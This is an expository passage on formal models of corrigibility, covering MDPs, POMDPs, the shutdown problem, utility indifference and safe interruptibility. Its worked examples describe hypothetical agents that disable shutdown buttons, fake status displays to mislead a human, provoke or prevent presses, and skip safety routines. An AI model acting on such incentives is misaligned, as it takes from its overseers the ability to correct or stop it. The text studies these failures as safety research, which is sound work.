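# Formal models of corrigibility in Markov decision processes with hidden states and human responses

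## Modelling an agent, a hidden state and a human who can intervene

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without preventing it, provoking it or manipulating the people who decide on it. The agent may be a robot, a trading program or a chatbot, so long as it picks actions in pursuit of a goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) brought the term into AI safety research. It starts from the fact that an agent usually gets more of what it aims at if it keeps running and keeps its aim. A system that maximises almost any utility function (a rule that scores outcomes with numbers) therefore has a reason to resist people who want to switch it off or rewrite it, even if its designers didn't give it that reason.

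Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists three reasons for changing an agent's goal: someone specified the goal wrongly, the agent generalised badly from sound training examples, or the developer's preferences have since changed. Hudson also treats shutdown as a change of goal, to the goal of shutting down immediately. Much of the formal work studies only shutdown, because a single shutdown button already raises the main difficulties.

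Soares and colleagues informally describe the minimum they want from a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

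### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of world states, and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects for taking action a in state s.

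"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there. A modeller can still represent a supervisor who loses patience after three mistakes by including the number of mistakes in the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this method always works, since a state can include the entire past.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the agent can meet. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring. The return from time t onwards is

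Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy reads it as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic and cares only about the next reward. Where the number of steps is fixed and known, γ can be 1, and the return is then a plain sum.

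The value of a policy is its expected return. It satisfies the recursion

V_π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V_π(s′)

with the sum running over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the world goes next. An optimal policy has the highest value available. To say that an agent has an incentive to disable its button is, in this setting, to say that disabling it has a higher value than leaving it alone.

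### Hidden states and beliefs

In an MDP the agent always knows the state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. Kaelbling and colleagues add two items to the tuple: Ω, a set of observations, and O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has brought the world to state s′. The agent now acts on a belief b, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

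b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)] / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over all the states s the world might have been in gives the probability of landing in s′. The factor O weights that probability by how likely the observation is in s′. The denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares and a goal on the third. The robot cannot tell the other three squares apart and starts with a belief of one third in each. An attempt to move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves the robot west. If the robot tries to move east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries again and still does not see the goal, its belief that it is on the easternmost square rises to 0.736.

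The agent's current belief about the hidden state contains everything in the history that would help it choose, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every observation reveals the state. Murphy calls solving a POMDP exactly "wildly intractable", but a very small example is enough to show the problem with shutdown.

### A ten-step job

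An agent runs a machine for ten steps and collects a reward of 1 for every step of work. With probability 0.3 the machine has a fault that the agent cannot see. If there is a fault, the human notices it after step 1 and presses a shutdown button, and from then on the agent collects nothing. On step 1 the agent can either work normally or spend the step disabling the button. The length of the job is fixed, so rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

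If the agent works normally, it gets a reward of 1 for the first step and then, with probability 0.7, another 9, so its expected total is 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3. If it disables the button, it gets 0 for the first step and then 9 for certain. The optimal policy is therefore to disable the button, even though the reward function has no term for the button or the human.

The human counts differently. Each sound step gives her 1 and each faulty step costs her 2.

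| | Machine sound (0.7) | Machine faulty (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the agent, working normally | 10 | 1 | 7.3 |
| To the agent, disabling the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| To the human, if the agent works normally | 10 | −2 | 6.4 |
| To the human, if the agent disables the button | 9 | −18 | 0.9 |

The agent gains 1.7 by its choice and the human loses 5.5.

Beliefs matter once the agent has evidence of its own. Disabling the button uses one step and saves nine if there is a fault, so the agent gains by disabling it whenever its belief in a fault exceeds 1/9. Suppose that before step 1 a warning light comes on for 80% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones. If the light stays dark, the belief falls from 0.3 to 0.06/0.69, about 0.09, and the agent works normally. If it comes on, the belief rises to 0.24/0.31, about 0.77, and the agent disables the button. If the machines had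 no warning light, the agent would disable the button on all of them. With the light, it disables the button on 80% of the faulty machines and 10% of the sound ones, so most of the machines that keep a working button are sound ones, on which the human would never have pressed it.

Discounting weakens the agent's incentive to disable the button. At γ = 0.9, disabling is still better, with a value of 5.51 against 4.86 for working normally. Working normally becomes better when γ is below about 0.79, or when the job lasts only four steps. A short-sighted agent leaves the button alone because it places little value on the steps it would lose if the button were pressed. Hudson observes that myopic goals are often corrigible in this way, but that they reduce performance because the agent also neglects anything whose benefits take time to arrive.

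### Three places for the human

The human in this job either presses or does not press, and a model can represent this in several ways. The simplest is to include her only through the transition probabilities. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes a first action a₁ and then observes o with probability p(o; a₁), where a press is one possible observation. For the ten-step job, the probability of a press is 0.3 after working and 0 after disabling. Hudson adds to the state the agent's current goal and a marker that records whether a proper update signal arrived and whether it changed the goal. Correction is then a transition to a state that contains a different goal.

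Such models leave out what the human knows and wants, so they cannot distinguish deception from sabotage. Suppose the agent spends step 1 faking a healthy status display, and the human sees nothing wrong and never presses the button. The probability of a press is 0 and the value to the agent is 9, the same as if the agent had cut the button's wire.

Other models make the human a second player. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define a game in which a human and a robot both act and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Only the human knows θ, the parameter that determines what she wants. Unlike earlier work that treated the human as part of the environment, the game models her as an actor, which they argue is necessary to capture her incentive to teach the robot. Because θ is the only private information, finding the best pair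 of policies reduces to solving a single-agent POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ. The robot then needs to track only the world state and its belief about θ.

In that game, both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives each player separate observations, drawn from a joint distribution O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ), and each policy depends only on that player's own history. The model can therefore represent faking the display as an action that makes the human's observation less informative about the state.

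In these games, the agent and the human share a reward. If the agent in the ten-step job collected the human's payoffs, it would compare 6.4 with 0.9 and leave the button alone. Using this model therefore means assuming that the designer has already got the agent to pursue what the human wants, which Hudson calls a difficult open problem.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, fix the human's behaviour again but keep it visible, as a response rule in a causal diagram:

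D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the agent's first decision, H is the human's request (0 means "shut down"), and D₂ is the agent's decision on whether to obey. S records whether the agent and any subagents have shut down, and U is the human's utility. The rule for H can be any rule, rational or not, that takes what the human can see, plus random noise, and returns a request. The intervention do(H = 0) replaces this rule with the constant answer "shut down" and leaves everything else in place. In the ten-step job, it would stop the agent that faked the display but not the one that cut the wire. The diagram therefore distinguishes two cases that the probabilities alone did not.

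The diagram covers only one request. Carey and Everitt defend this by describing the diagram as a snapshot of a longer process, in which D₂ is the decision at time t and D₁ represents all earlier decisions.

### Five desiderata

For the shutdown case Soares and colleagues replace their informal description with conditions on a utility function U. They assume that the programmers have written a normal utility, U_N, which is a first attempt at stating their goals and for that reason not to be trusted, and a shutdown utility, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a U with these properties:

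- D1: U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
- D2: U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
- D3: U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
- D4: U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
- D5: Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

In the ten-step job, disabling the button violates D2. If the agent could ignore the press, it would do that instead to get the full 10, which violates D1. If the designer rewards the agent for being shut down and the reward is too large, the agent has a motive to get the button pressed, contrary to D3. Utility indifference tries to avoid both resisting a press and seeking one by adjusting the agent's utility so that it expects the same value with or without a press. D4 covers an agent that spends step 1 starting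 a second program to carry on with the job. The agent obeys the press when it comes, but the second program keeps the machine running, and the nine steps still count towards the agent's goal. Without D5, an agent that never starts work would be a trivial solution to the whole problem.

The list is narrower than the informal description. It doesn't require the agent to repair a broken button, and it covers manipulation only when it bears on whether the button is pressed. D4 and D5 can also conflict, because keeping successors obedient may reduce U_N, and Soares and colleagues leave open how much U_N an agent should give up. In 2015 they knew of no solution that met all five.

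Soares and colleagues deliberately made all five conditions about incentives. If an agent has a motive to mislead its programmers, penalising deception still leaves it with a reason to search for ways of influencing their beliefs that the definition of "deception" misses. Soares and colleagues want a system that never runs this search. Carey and Everitt instead define their property by the agent's behaviour and its consequences. Behaviour is easier to test, because a tester does not need access to the agent's internals or to assume that it maximises a utility function.

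### Questions to put to a model

Results about corrigibility depend partly on what "doing nothing" means, which is easy to overlook. In the ten-step job it could mean working as usual, idling for the first step, or shutting down, which are worth 7.3, 6.3 and 0 to the agent. A model that includes a no-op, an action or imagined baseline that stands for the agent doing nothing, needs a single meaning for it. Stopping can also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues mention an agent in charge of heavy machinery on a building site, where halting immediately could endanger people nearby.

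Who sees which part of the state also matters. Here the human learns of the fault and the agent does not. If she couldn't notice it, she would expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 from each step and would never press. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a two-player model in which a robot can let a human switch it off, mentions that the two may have different information about the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models this difference by giving each player a separate observation.

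These models also depend on what the designer and the human know. Computing the 7.3 requires knowing how often the machine is faulty and how the human reacts. Soares and colleagues note that designers may not know such expectations when they build the agent, and that the expectations can shift widely while it runs. Hudson's model requires a marker that separates proper update signals from all others. Emmons and colleagues prove that the human can form calibrated beliefs about the world under a demanding condition, which is that she knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy.

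Two results about desiderata D1 to D5 apply to different environments. Hudson reports a construction that satisfies D1, D2, D3 and D5, with an extension for D4. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no single reward function, maximised as a discounted sum, meets all five across a certain class of finite POMDPs with a shutdown action. That class gives the agent an action that permanently rewrites its own rewards, while Hudson's construction lets the agent refuse updates without penalty.

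## The three-step shutdown model and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues examine desiderata D1 to D5 in a three-step model. The agent first takes an action a₁ from a finite set A₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation o from a finite set O. The button is pressed exactly when o belongs to a subset of O called Press. Finally, the agent takes an action a₂ from a finite set A₂, which includes ways of shutting down.

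The first action can influence whether the human presses the button, and the second determines whether the agent obeys. In the ten-step job, a₁ would be step 1 and a₂ would stand for the other nine steps. The human appears only in p(o; a₁), the probability of observing o after a₁. A single utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) assigns a value to the whole history, whereas an MDP would add up rewards step by step.

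The agent plans backwards. For every first action and observation it works out its best reply,

A₂(a₁, o) = the a₂ that maximises U(a₁, o, a₂),

and then it chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, given that it will reply in this way:

E[U; a₁] = Σ p(o; a₁) × U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o))

with the sum running over all observations o.

### A fixed payoff for shutting down

The obvious way to combine the normal utility U_N and the shutdown utility U_S is to let U equal U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The simplest U_S assigns utility c if the agent shuts down after a press and a smaller utility if it does anything else. If U_S were the agent's only goal, the size of c would make no difference, because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the agent's preferences. Once U_S is combined with U_N, the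 size of c matters a great deal, because the agent compares c with the utility it could get by carrying on.

Suppose the default action is worth 10 under U_N if no press comes, and the probability of a press is then 0.5. The agent could instead put some effort into talking the programmers out of pressing. That is worth 9 and lowers the probability to 0.1. It could also put the same effort into provoking them, which is worth 9 as well and raises the probability to 0.9. After a press it shuts down and gets c, whatever it did before. The expected utilities are

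- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- preventing the press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- provoking the press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c

Preventing the press beats the default when c is below 7.75. Provoking it beats the default when c is above 10.25.

| Payoff c | Default | Preventing | Provoking | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | prevents the press |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | default |
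| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | default |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | provokes the press |

Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues state this in general. Let v be the value of the manipulative action under U_N if no press comes, χ its cost compared with the default, δ the amount by which it shifts the probability of a press, and q the probability of no press after the default action. Switching from the default to prevention changes the agent's expected utility by

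−qχ + δ(v − c)

The first term is the utility the agent loses by manipulating when nobody would have pressed anyway. The second is the gain from getting v instead of c when the manipulation averts a press. The total is positive when c < v − qχ/δ = 9 − 1.25 = 7.75. The same calculation for provocation gives c > v + qχ/δ = 10.25.

A payoff that is too low therefore violates D2, and one that is too high violates D3. Soares and colleagues regard a payoff that is too high as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

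The safe range also shrinks as the penalty for manipulation falls. If the two manipulative actions reduce utility by only 0.1, so that each is worth 9.9, the default is the best action only when c is between 9.775 and 10.025. If they carry no penalty, the only safe value of c is 10, the maximum of U_N when nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues recommend that value for this simple case.

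The same results apply beyond shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation of the 2015 paper, derives them using a casino gambler who has an even chance of winning $100 or $10. The gambler should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if the chance of winning it rises enough. Anyone who maximises an expected value will likewise give up some value to shift the odds between two outcomes of different worth, such as the button being pressed or not pressed.

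The two inequalities also describe manipulation only roughly. An agent might put extra effort into making a new subagent obedient, and the programmers might be less inclined to press the button because they saw it do so. That action reduces utility under U_N and lowers the probability of a press, so it satisfies both inequalities, but nobody would object to it.

A designer who picks c = 10 has to know the right value before the agent starts, and that value has to stay right. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now expects far more utility from continuing than from shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. After a heavy loss, it would have a reason to get the button pressed.

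### The correction term

Utility indifference replaces the fixed payoff with one calculated from the agent's own expectations. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010). *Utility indifference* describes an AI with explosives attached and a person in another room who can detonate them. If the AI loses utility by being blown up, it has a motive to seize the detonator before it misbehaves. If it were indifferent to the explosion but otherwise unchanged, it would probably misbehave without touching the detonator, because seizing it would add a step that could fail.

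Armstrong makes the detonation depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, which lets the explosion go ahead with very high probability. Among all worlds that share the same history up to X, U(E₁) is the average utility if the explosion goes ahead and U(E₀) is the average if it does not. The designer adds U(E₀) − U(E₁) to the utility of every world in which the explosion goes ahead. Both averages are then U(E₀), so the agent gains nothing by changing the odds of X.

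Soares and colleagues adapt a later form of the technique, which they credit to *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). In their version, the press itself takes the place of X, and the agent switches to a different utility function when it comes:

- U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o is not in Press
- U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o is in Press

U_S may now be any function that rewards shutdown. In particular it may depend on a₁, so that it can penalise an agent for having built a successor that ignores the button. The correction f(a₁) has to make the two cases equally attractive after every first action:

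E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S + f(a₁) | press; a₁]

Since f(a₁) is a constant once the agent has chosen a₁, it can be taken out of the expectation, which gives

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term compensates the agent for everything it would have achieved without a press, so the agent has no motive to prevent one. The second subtracts whatever the agent expects to get from U_S, which removes its motive to cause a press.

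One can work out the agent's last action in every case before calculating f, because f(a₁) does not depend on a₂. After a press, f adds the same amount to the score of every possible a₂, so the best a₂ is the one that maximises U_S. If no press comes, f plays no part and the best a₂ maximises U_N. The definition is therefore not circular, even though U contains f and the expectations in f depend on how the agent uses U to choose a₂.

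The same argument proves that after the shutdown button is pressed, the agent acts exactly as an agent with the utility function U_S would (Theorem 3), which satisfies D1.

Suppose, in the example above, that U_S assigns 6 to shutting down. If a press were always worth 6, the agent would prevent it. With the correction, f is 10 − 6 = 4 after the default action and 9 − 6 = 3 after either manipulative action. A press is then worth 10 after the default action and 9 after the others, the same as no press in each case. The expected utilities are therefore 10, 9 and 9, and they do not depend on the press probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9.

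### Acting as if nobody will press

Theorem 4 makes this general. Write v_N(a₁) for E[U_N | no press; a₁], the value of a first action under U_N given that no press comes, and let p be the probability of a press after a₁. Splitting the expected utility into the two cases gives

E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) × v_N(a₁) + p × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁))

Substituting the definition of f into the second bracket cancels the U_S terms and leaves v_N(a₁). Hence

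E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) × v_N(a₁) + p × v_N(a₁) = v_N(a₁)

The agent ranks its first actions by v_N alone. It will not give up any v_N to make a press more or less likely, so it has no incentive for either kind of manipulation in Theorems 1 and 2.

Theorem 5 follows directly. Before the observation, the agent chooses as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody will press the button, and if nobody does, it continues to maximise U_N. On one reading, this is what D5 requires. The agent's beliefs do not change, and p(o; a₁) still contains the correct probability of a press, but that probability no longer affects its choice.

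In the ten-step job, the uncorrected agent compares 7.3 for working normally with 9 for disabling the button. Working normally earns the full 10 if nobody presses the button, so the corrected agent compares 10 with 9 and leaves the button alone.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* also illustrates this result with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss determines which one she keeps. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box until it matches the red. Her best strategy is to put all $100 in the red box, as if she were sure to get it. She no longer cares how the coin lands or what she puts in the blue box.

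### No price for obedient successors

The neglected blue box represents everything the agent could do in advance to make a shutdown go well. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It can include a routine that safely halts the machinery when someone presses the shutdown button, or it can leave the routine out to save effort.

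Suppose the routine costs 0.01 under U_N, and U_S gives −1,000 if a press comes and the machinery keeps running.

| | Value if no press comes | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the halt routine | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Without the halt routine | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the routine out. U_S includes a penalty of 1,000, but f cancels it by subtracting the expected value of U_S. By Theorem 6, the agent prefers whichever of two actions is better under v_N, however small the difference and however much worse that action is under U_S. This follows directly from Theorem 4, because U_S does not appear in v_N.

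The wiki entry *utility indifference* attributes the failure to the minus sign and draws the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". It also applies the argument to an agent that can rewrite its own code. Such an agent will drop its shutdown function as soon as keeping it has any disadvantage, because the larger correction cancels the expected disaster after a button press.

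The agent neglects to prepare for shutdown. Once the button is pressed, Theorem 3 applies and the agent does the best it still can under U_S. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses the example of an AI that coordinates drones and should land them before it switches itself off. If the drones can still land when the button is pressed, the agent will land them. But it won't keep fuel in reserve for a landing, or choose a route near an airfield, if that slows its normal work at all. If preparing doesn't slow its normal work, the agent is indifferent, and whether it prepares depends on how it breaks ties.

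Soares and colleagues think this would be hard to fix, because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent to the button. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the press will not sacrifice any expected U_N to ensure obedience it expects never to need. On a strict reading, D5 therefore unavoidably conflicts with D4 whenever ensuring obedience would lower expected U_N.

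Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, attributes part of the failure to Soares and colleagues' model, which places the utility function outside the world. Nothing can damage or replace it there, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman instead makes the reward function part of the world state, which gives the agent a reason to keep it intact. This addresses the problem well when the agent might rewrite itself, but less well for the construction machinery, because leaving out the halt routine does not change the agent's own utility function, and the arithmetic in the table stays the same.

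### An arm that presses the button on tails

Theorem 4 implies that the agent never accepts a lower v_N in order to influence the button. The agent may still influence the button, because some ways of doing so raise v_N.

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin flip. The agent now observes whether the shutdown button has been pressed and how a fair coin has landed. U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can either just watch or first build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

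If it watches, whether a press happens has nothing to do with the coin, so

v_N(watch) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads. Given no press, heads is certain, so

v_N(arm) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, so half the time it lands tails and the agent is shut down. But in those cases the bonus in f gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and with the arm in place that is the value of heads.

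This failure can occur however small the chance of winning. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 9 and a gamble that yields 10 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise nothing. It takes the gamble and builds an arm that presses the button whenever it loses. It scores this plan at 10, although the plan's expected value under U_N is 0.01 and the agent shuts down in 999 cases out of 1,000. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive after every loss, so that the programmers press the button. This behavior violates D3.

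D2 fails in the reverse case, where an arm that presses the button on heads already exists. Because v_N is 0 while the arm stands and 5 once it is gone, the agent removes it. The programmers might act like such an arm. Soares and colleagues point out that if the programmers tend to shut the agent down when it gets what it regards as very good news, the agent has a motive to change that tendency.

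The same distortion can arise without any arm or interference, when the human knows something about a hidden state that the agent does not. Suppose U_N counts only sound output in the ten-step job, so that the job yields 10 if the machine is sound and 0 if it is faulty. As before, the probability of a fault is 0.3 and the human presses the button whenever there is one. The agent can begin with a check that repairs any fault but lowers utility by 1. The job yields 7 on average without the check and 9 with it, so a plain U_N-maximiser that nobody could shut down would run the check. The indifferent agent plans only for the case in which the human does not press the button. The machine must be sound in that case, so the agent expects 10 without the check and 9 with it, and skips the check. The agent does less to avoid faults when the human catches them more reliably. This is an example of what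 Soares and colleagues observe, that the agent fulfils even D5 in an undesirable way.

The problem comes from conditioning on the fact that no press *happened*, which gives information about the coin or the machine because a press would have been evidence about them. Soares and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for, and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this part of the problem. This would mean supposing that something *stopped* the press from happening and left the coin as it was, so that the arm and mere watching would both be worth 5. Causal indifference takes up that suggestion.

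Armstrong's original scheme avoids the arm differently, by comparing only worlds with the same history up to X. If a lost toss leads to a press, and X then decides whether the signal gets through, the agent receives the value of having lost the toss and carried on, which is 0. The agent therefore gains nothing from the arm as long as it cannot influence X. But Soares and colleagues note that such an agent still acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and takes bad gambles. Suppose it knows that someone will press, and that X will let the signal through 99 times in 100. A bet that loses it 100 if the signal gets through and wins it 10 if the signal doesn't has an expected value of −98.9. The agent accepts the bet because the correction sets the value of every world in which the signal gets through to the average value of the worlds in which it doesn't, and in those worlds the agent wins 10.

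*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents the events in a different order. The casino puts $50 in the red box, which is the expected amount in the blue box while the coin is covered, and then uncovers the coin. If it shows tails, the blue box is empty and the player wants someone to press the button that gives her the red one. In the three-step model, the agent cannot act between the coin being uncovered and the button being pressed, so it has to build the arm beforehand. In a longer model, it could wait to see the coin, and a correction calculated at the start would by then be out of date. Soares and colleagues mention in a note that an agent with many actions and observations would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

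### Whether another combination would do better

All these are failures of one way of combining U_N and U_S, which adds a correction term to U_S. A different U, perhaps a non-linear one, might make an agent maximise U_N until the press and U_S afterwards without the side effects. Whether such a U exists depends on what "maximise U_N until the press" means for the first action.

If it means choosing the a₁ with the highest v_N, the question is trivial. That rule and the natural rule for the last action (maximise U_S after a press and U_N otherwise) determine what the agent does in every situation, apart from ties. Many different utility functions lead to this behaviour, which includes building the arm and leaving out the halt routine.

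If it means something else, the question is underspecified until somebody supplies another rule, and a proof cannot tell us which rule captures what people want from a corrigible agent. There are several candidates. Maximising the plain expectation of U_N, with a shutdown counted as lost output, brings back the agent that disables its button. The wiki entry mentions another, which gives the two cases fixed weights whatever the real probability of a press, for instance

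0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a₁]

Under this rule, the plan with the halt routine in the construction example is worth about 7.5 and the plan without it is worth −242.5, so the agent now writes the routine. In the coin example, if shutting down is worth the same under U_S however the coin lands, building the arm still beats watching by 0.75 × (10 − 5) = 3.75. The two failures therefore have separate causes. The agent neglects its successors because U_S has no weight in its first choice, and it builds the arm because it conditions on the absence of a press.

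Later work restated this problem using conditions on preferences instead of a formula for U, and proved results about it. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* derives a conflict between a weak form of indifference and sensible betting. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that satisfy innocuous-looking conditions. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that the desired behaviour requires incomplete preferences, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking.

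### What the designer has to supply

To build an indifferent agent, a designer needs a press event that the agent can recognise, a usable U_S and the two conditional expectations in f.

The model assumes that the agent can always tell whether an observation belongs to Press. The set includes presses by the agent's own arm as well as those by a worried programmer, so the trick of pressing the button with the arm works. Excluding presses that the agent arranged would block the trick, but the designer would then need a test for who or what caused a press.

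Soares and colleagues assume that U_S is already specified, which they call unrealistic. For a program on one computer that has hardly touched the outside world, shutting down could mean saving its state to disk and cutting the power. Shutdown is harder to specify for an agent that is partway through constructing a building. If it includes taking down what the agent has started, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days. If it includes disposing of dangerous materials, the agent may satisfy the written instruction in a way nobody intended. These gaps are serious because, by Theorem 3, the agent pursues U_S exactly as written after a press.

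Designers may be unable to calculate the expectations in f in advance, so in practice the agent would have to do it itself. Armstrong similarly argues that humans are unlikely to be able to sort possible worlds by their history. An AI would be much better at this, but leaving the job to it is potentially dangerous because the AI would also be improving itself and its view of the world.

If the designer estimates f and gets it wrong by an amount e, the agent values a press at v_N + e. In the example with the default worth 10, the expected utilities become 10 + 0.5e for the default, 9 + 0.1e for preventing the press and 9 + 0.9e for provoking it. The agent prevents the press if e is below −2.5 and provokes it if e is above 2.5. In general, the estimate can be off by up to χ/δ in either direction before the agent manipulates, where χ is the utility it loses by manipulating and δ is the resulting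 change in the probability of a press. If the agent can influence people with little loss of utility, the estimate has to be almost exact.

The expectations may also be undefined. If the agent is certain that a press will come, E[U_N | no press] is an average over events of probability zero, so computing it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong gave this as a reason to use a quantum measurement, whose outcome nobody can predict with certainty. A press, however, can sometimes be predicted with certainty. In the ten-step job, an agent that knew about the fault could be sure of a press after working normally, and f would then be undefined.

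Holtman ran into this problem in a simulation where an agent runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and loses 2 for each one it makes after that. It earns 1 for each electric car throughout. In any step, it can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Because the simulated agent predicts the press with certainty, Holtman had to assign a value to the undefined terms and somewhat arbitrarily chose zero. With this many-step version of Soares and colleagues' correction, the agent lobbied for a later press at every lobbying strength Holtman reports.

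Holtman then removed the two conditions and used E[U_N; a₁] − E[U_S; a₁], which is always defined. The agent stopped lobbying where lobbying was weak, but where it was strong, the agent lobbied for an earlier press. The formula values the last action before the press a second time. Nine petrol cars count as +18 under U_N and −18 under U_S, so the press brought a spurious bonus of 36. Rewards in this simulation are discounted over time, so the bonus was worth more if the press came earlier.

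Carey and Everitt list further conditions under which utility indifference, with a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, makes an agent shut down whenever the human asks. Whatever the agent does first, it must still be able to obey at its second decision. Every instruction must have a positive probability under every policy. Shutting down must never leave the human with expected utility below a neutral level. Finally, an agent that plans as if no shutdown request will come must still leave the human in a position to ask for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping is better than continuing.

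The construction agent breaks the first condition when it leaves out the halt routine, because it can then no longer stop the machinery. The agent in the ten-step job breaks the second when it disables the button, which reduces the probability of a press to zero. The last condition is the hardest to secure by design. Faking the status display in the ten-step job takes the agent a step of work, so an indifferent agent has no reason to do it. If an honest display took more effort than a misleading one, the same agent would choose the misleading one, and the human would not know she had a reason to press the button.

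## Indifference over many steps: interruption, causal intervention and rewritten rewards

The correction term f covers one press between two actions. A robot in daily use may be stopped hundreds of times, and if it learns from experience, every stop affects what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or get a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The reward function contains no mistake, but the robot learns to stay inside because the interruptions reduce the reward it gets from working outside.

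### Overriding the agent's actions

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make the interruption part of the agent instead of part of its environment. A stop signal then leaves the task as it was and temporarily replaces the agent's policy with an interruption policy, π_INT, which might make the robot stand still or step back from a cliff. The agent's behaviour becomes

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

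Here h is the history of actions and observations, and π is the agent's own policy, called the base policy. I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the agent should be interrupted after history h, for instance because an operator has sent a signal. The cap θₜ limits the probability that the override takes effect at time t. It rises to 1 over time, so a valid stop signal sometimes fails early in training.

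A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, some sequence of caps rising to 1 makes this difference shrink to zero:

V(optimal policy, from h onwards) − V(π, from h onwards)

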